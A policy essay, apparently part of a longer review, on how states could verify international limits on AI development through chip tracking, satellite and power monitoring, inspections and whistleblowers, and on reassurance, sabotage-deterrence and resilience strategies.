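One proposal is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on separate hardware and supply them only to countries that follow the same rules. Rockets are the precedent. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into remote underground silos to protect them, which had the unintended effect of letting outsiders tell the two apart.

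A watermark identifies a weapon only if the owner is willing to identify it, so a missing watermark proves nothing. The cartel would also do little to slow a race to superintelligence, because a civilian laboratory could win it.

Vaynman and Volpe also say that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on specialised factories. That is hard to accept for chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that one company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, TSMC makes almost all of those chips, and three firms make the fast memory that goes with them. DeepSeek's success shows that denying a country chips may not stop its developers, but an inspector has the easier job of finding out where the chips go.

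### What outsiders can see

Nvidia's H100 chip uses 700 watts, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues. Servers and cooling add to that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. A site with 100,000 would therefore draw roughly 120 to 130 megawatts. Power lines for a site that size are visible even in public satellite images. According to the draft treaty, electricity records are also less sensitive than most intelligence, so governments could share them more easily.

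Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. They acknowledge that this figure comes from one open study. In that study, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better.

Checking a promise of restraint could mean inspecting hundreds of data centres. *Compute at Scale* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, estimated that the world had 110 to 225 data centres above 100 megawatts and another 225 to 1,100 between 10 and 100 megawatts, for a total of 335 to 1,325 and a best guess of about 540. The estimate probably missed many data centres in China, and companies have built many more since.

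There seems to be no newer worldwide count. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*, updated in August 2026, covers only the 75 AI sites in North America, Europe and Asia that the research group has verified. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers find sites through news, company announcements and satellite images, then use building permits to help estimate their power and computing capacity. At the project's launch, the 13 large American sites it tracked held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

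Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to inspecting data centres. AI accounted for less than a fifth of the power that data centres used in 2024, so inspectors who visited every large one would find no AI chips at most of them. Some sites also hold classified government systems that no state wants to show. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips, so inspectors would have far fewer places to start. Public research has already traced many of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, though not always to a building. Chinese owners held another 1.1 million, and smaller or unknown owners held the remaining 3.4 million.

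An agreement that relied on spotting large sites would soon go out of date. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 H100s when governments sign would need about 11,000 after two years and 3,700 after three, which is fewer than satellites can reliably find. The draft treaty would monitor groups of chips as small as 16 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding undeclared sites is the part of verification most likely to fail first. If countries tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for older ones only once, when the agreement began, so an early agreement would be much easier to check than a late one.

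### Checking what the chips are doing

A satellite can show that a data centre is large, but not whether it is training a banned model or answering customers' questions. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job in two. Inspectors have to confirm that a country uses its declared chips as it says, and that it has no large undeclared use. They describe six "layers" of checks, each of which could in principle do the whole job:

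| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but not secure enough against a state |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared use | Needs development, though engineers could fit some versions to existing chips |
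| Sensors | Meters measure things such as power use, and trusted computers re-run some of the declared work to see whether the total adds up | Needs development, though engineers could fit some versions to existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Could start now |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Each country uses its own spies and intercepted messages | Already in use, but hard for third parties to confirm |

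The three layers that depend on people are ready because they need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. If each person in a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 87% when 200 people know and 18% when 20 know. These figures hold only if people decide independently, and a state that frightens its staff lowers everyone's chance of reporting at once.

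Physical inspection could also begin at once. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. To learn what the chips are doing, inspectors could read the code for a short time, record the pattern of power use for each permitted task, and then rely on power meters. Because inspectors would learn valuable secrets, Scher and Thiergart suggest they might have to live on site, with limited contact with home, until the secrets were out of date. Washington and Beijing seem unlikely to accept this soon.

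Another of their ideas would reveal much less. Inspectors would make sure that chips were in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. A model that answers questions in text sends out little data, but chips in different groups have to exchange enormous amounts to train a large model together. The owner could therefore keep serving customers but not use the chips for a large training run, and inspectors would not have to read the code. This comes closest to avoiding Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. Scher and Thiergart think it would need only small changes to existing technology, plus physical access.

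The more ambitious methods take longer. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to three years to add a secure processor to existing chips or servers, and two to five years to design more secure chips and wait for them to replace the old ones. Re-running a rival's work requires a data centre that both countries trust. That could take years of joint effort, because each would worry that the other had tampered with the hardware.

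Even perfect checks would show only that a country had obeyed the rule. Baker and colleagues stress that choosing a technical rule that reduces the danger is a separate problem. Researchers are far from agreeing on one. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals to ban training runs above a certain size, and the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest.

Scher and Thiergart believe countries could verify many agreements even at short notice, while Vaynman and Volpe believe the security risks will always outweigh the benefits. They disagree mostly about what governments would accept, because Scher and Thiergart explicitly assume strong political will. Baker and colleagues think a disaster or near miss could create that will, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did for nuclear arms control.

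### Promising not to exploit a lead

Patell and Guest consider a different promise, which the United States might make if it were about to develop very powerful AI well before anyone else. They ask how it could convince rivals that it would not use that lead to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". Rivals who did not believe the promise might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war, so the United States would have a selfish reason to reassure them.

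It could send costly signals, or it could give "foreclosure guarantees", meaning steps after which it would find trampling difficult or impossible. Some of the options they list need no major breakthrough:

- diplomacy
- writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave
- hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain abilities
- changes to government institutions, including who works on powerful AI, how officials may use it and who can take the country to war.

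More speculative mechanisms include escrow, in which a third party holds something until both sides meet agreed conditions. Some of these mechanisms depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

Patell and Guest find that commitment is hardest when everyone is certain that the United States will lead. A country with overwhelming power would have little to fear from foreign anger if it broke a public promise, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Even a huge financial penalty could look trivial if AI had made the economy many times larger. An aggressive government could therefore make the promise, wait until it had the advantage and then break it. A sincere government might also change its mind or lose an election.

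Rivals are unlikely to be certain that the United States will gain decisive power, which makes them easier to reassure. Suppose a rival would attack if it saw more than a 10% chance that the United States would gain such power and use it aggressively. If the rival is sure that the United States will gain the power, Washington has to convince it that the chance of aggressive intentions is below 10%. If the rival sees a 50% chance that such power is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, Washington only has to bring the rival's estimate of aggressive intentions below 40%. A rival that expects to catch up later also needs reassurance for a shorter time.

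Reputation also affects whether rivals believe a promise, and the US government's June 2026 order against foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 probably made its promises harder to believe.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on threats instead. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper describes a situation it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project, by cyberattack or, if that failed, by striking its data centres or power supply. Each country would hold back because it expected such an attempt to fail.

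Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the argument, which is partly a forecast, that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone and will therefore use force to prevent it. The threat is empty if they would not actually use force.

For the threat to work, a country also has to know which sites matter and how close its rival is while there is still time to act, and the rival has to believe that the country knows. Satellites can find the largest buildings, but Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that signs visible from outside could show whether computing is for an authorised purpose. Deterrence by sabotage therefore needs much of the same information as an arms agreement, but has no inspectors to provide it.

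Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is credible. There are too many targets, intelligence gathering is unreliable, and no clear threshold separates an acceptable project from one that justifies an attack. The last objection seems the most serious. Everyone can recognise a nuclear strike, but AI improves step by step, and governments would disagree about which step justified an attack. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Brundage, adds that a precise red line lets a rival safely go right up to it, whereas a vaguer threat might have kept the rival further away.

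Mueller also explains why a leader would struggle to deter sabotage by threatening to reply in kind. A country that is behind may gladly accept damage to its own weaker AI industry in exchange for damage to the leader's. If it expects to carry out the sabotage secretly, it may not fear retaliation at all. But if China plans to copy American results, it may not want to attack, since sabotage would only delay its own progress.

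Threats may be more useful as part of an agreement than as a replacement for one. Brundage suggests that countries agree on safety and security standards, then punish violations in stages. They could first withhold the next generation of chips, then impose tariffs or sanctions, and threaten military action only in extreme cases. A country would at least know in advance what would provoke a response. The penalties would also make cheating less attractive when the prize is large. In the example with G at 120, detection alone was not enough to deter cheating.

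### Living with a rival that might win

A country needs less reassurance if it can survive coming second. In his essay in the collection, James Fearon gives North Korea as an example. It has 2% of China's population, 7% of the United States' population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, a country so much weaker than its enemies would have needed a powerful ally. Fearon doubts that AGI would remove this protection, so he sees little reason for panic or for attacks on a rival's AI projects.

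He also thinks it is more useful to ask what AGI could not do than to imagine that it could do anything the laws of physics allow. It could not, for instance, predict an attack that a general had chosen by tossing a coin in private. If AGI could do anything physically possible, he writes, racing would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own leaders with such power, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere.

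If Fearon is right, people who expect a decisive victory greatly overestimate G, and countries could keep an agreement with weaker monitoring. But governments would have to be as confident of this as he is. He worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological weapons. He warns that governments would find such work very hard to monitor, because the same research has enormous peaceful benefits.

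Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy has a similar basis, drawing on developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The United States would prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons and make its own AI industry harder to cripple. It would still need to know roughly what weapons China was developing, but it would not need a promise from China or have to judge exactly how close China was to AGI.

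Rideout conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, which works only if each country's AI projects remain vulnerable. In his own essay, Mueller notes that a country cannot both protect its AI industry as fully as possible and leave it exposed to reassure a rival. He favours measures that avoid this conflict, such as spare capacity and better ways to identify attackers, because they make a country safer without threatening anyone. These measures still cost money and may slow AI development, so private companies may resist them.

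Rideout's weakness is that it protects a country mainly from its rivals. Spare data centres would not help much if a developer anywhere lost control of a superintelligence, and the strategy does nothing to make developers slow down. Governments that take this danger seriously would still need limits they could check. Scher and Thiergart advise them to start tracking existing chips now, because most lack the security features that would let inspectors check them remotely later.
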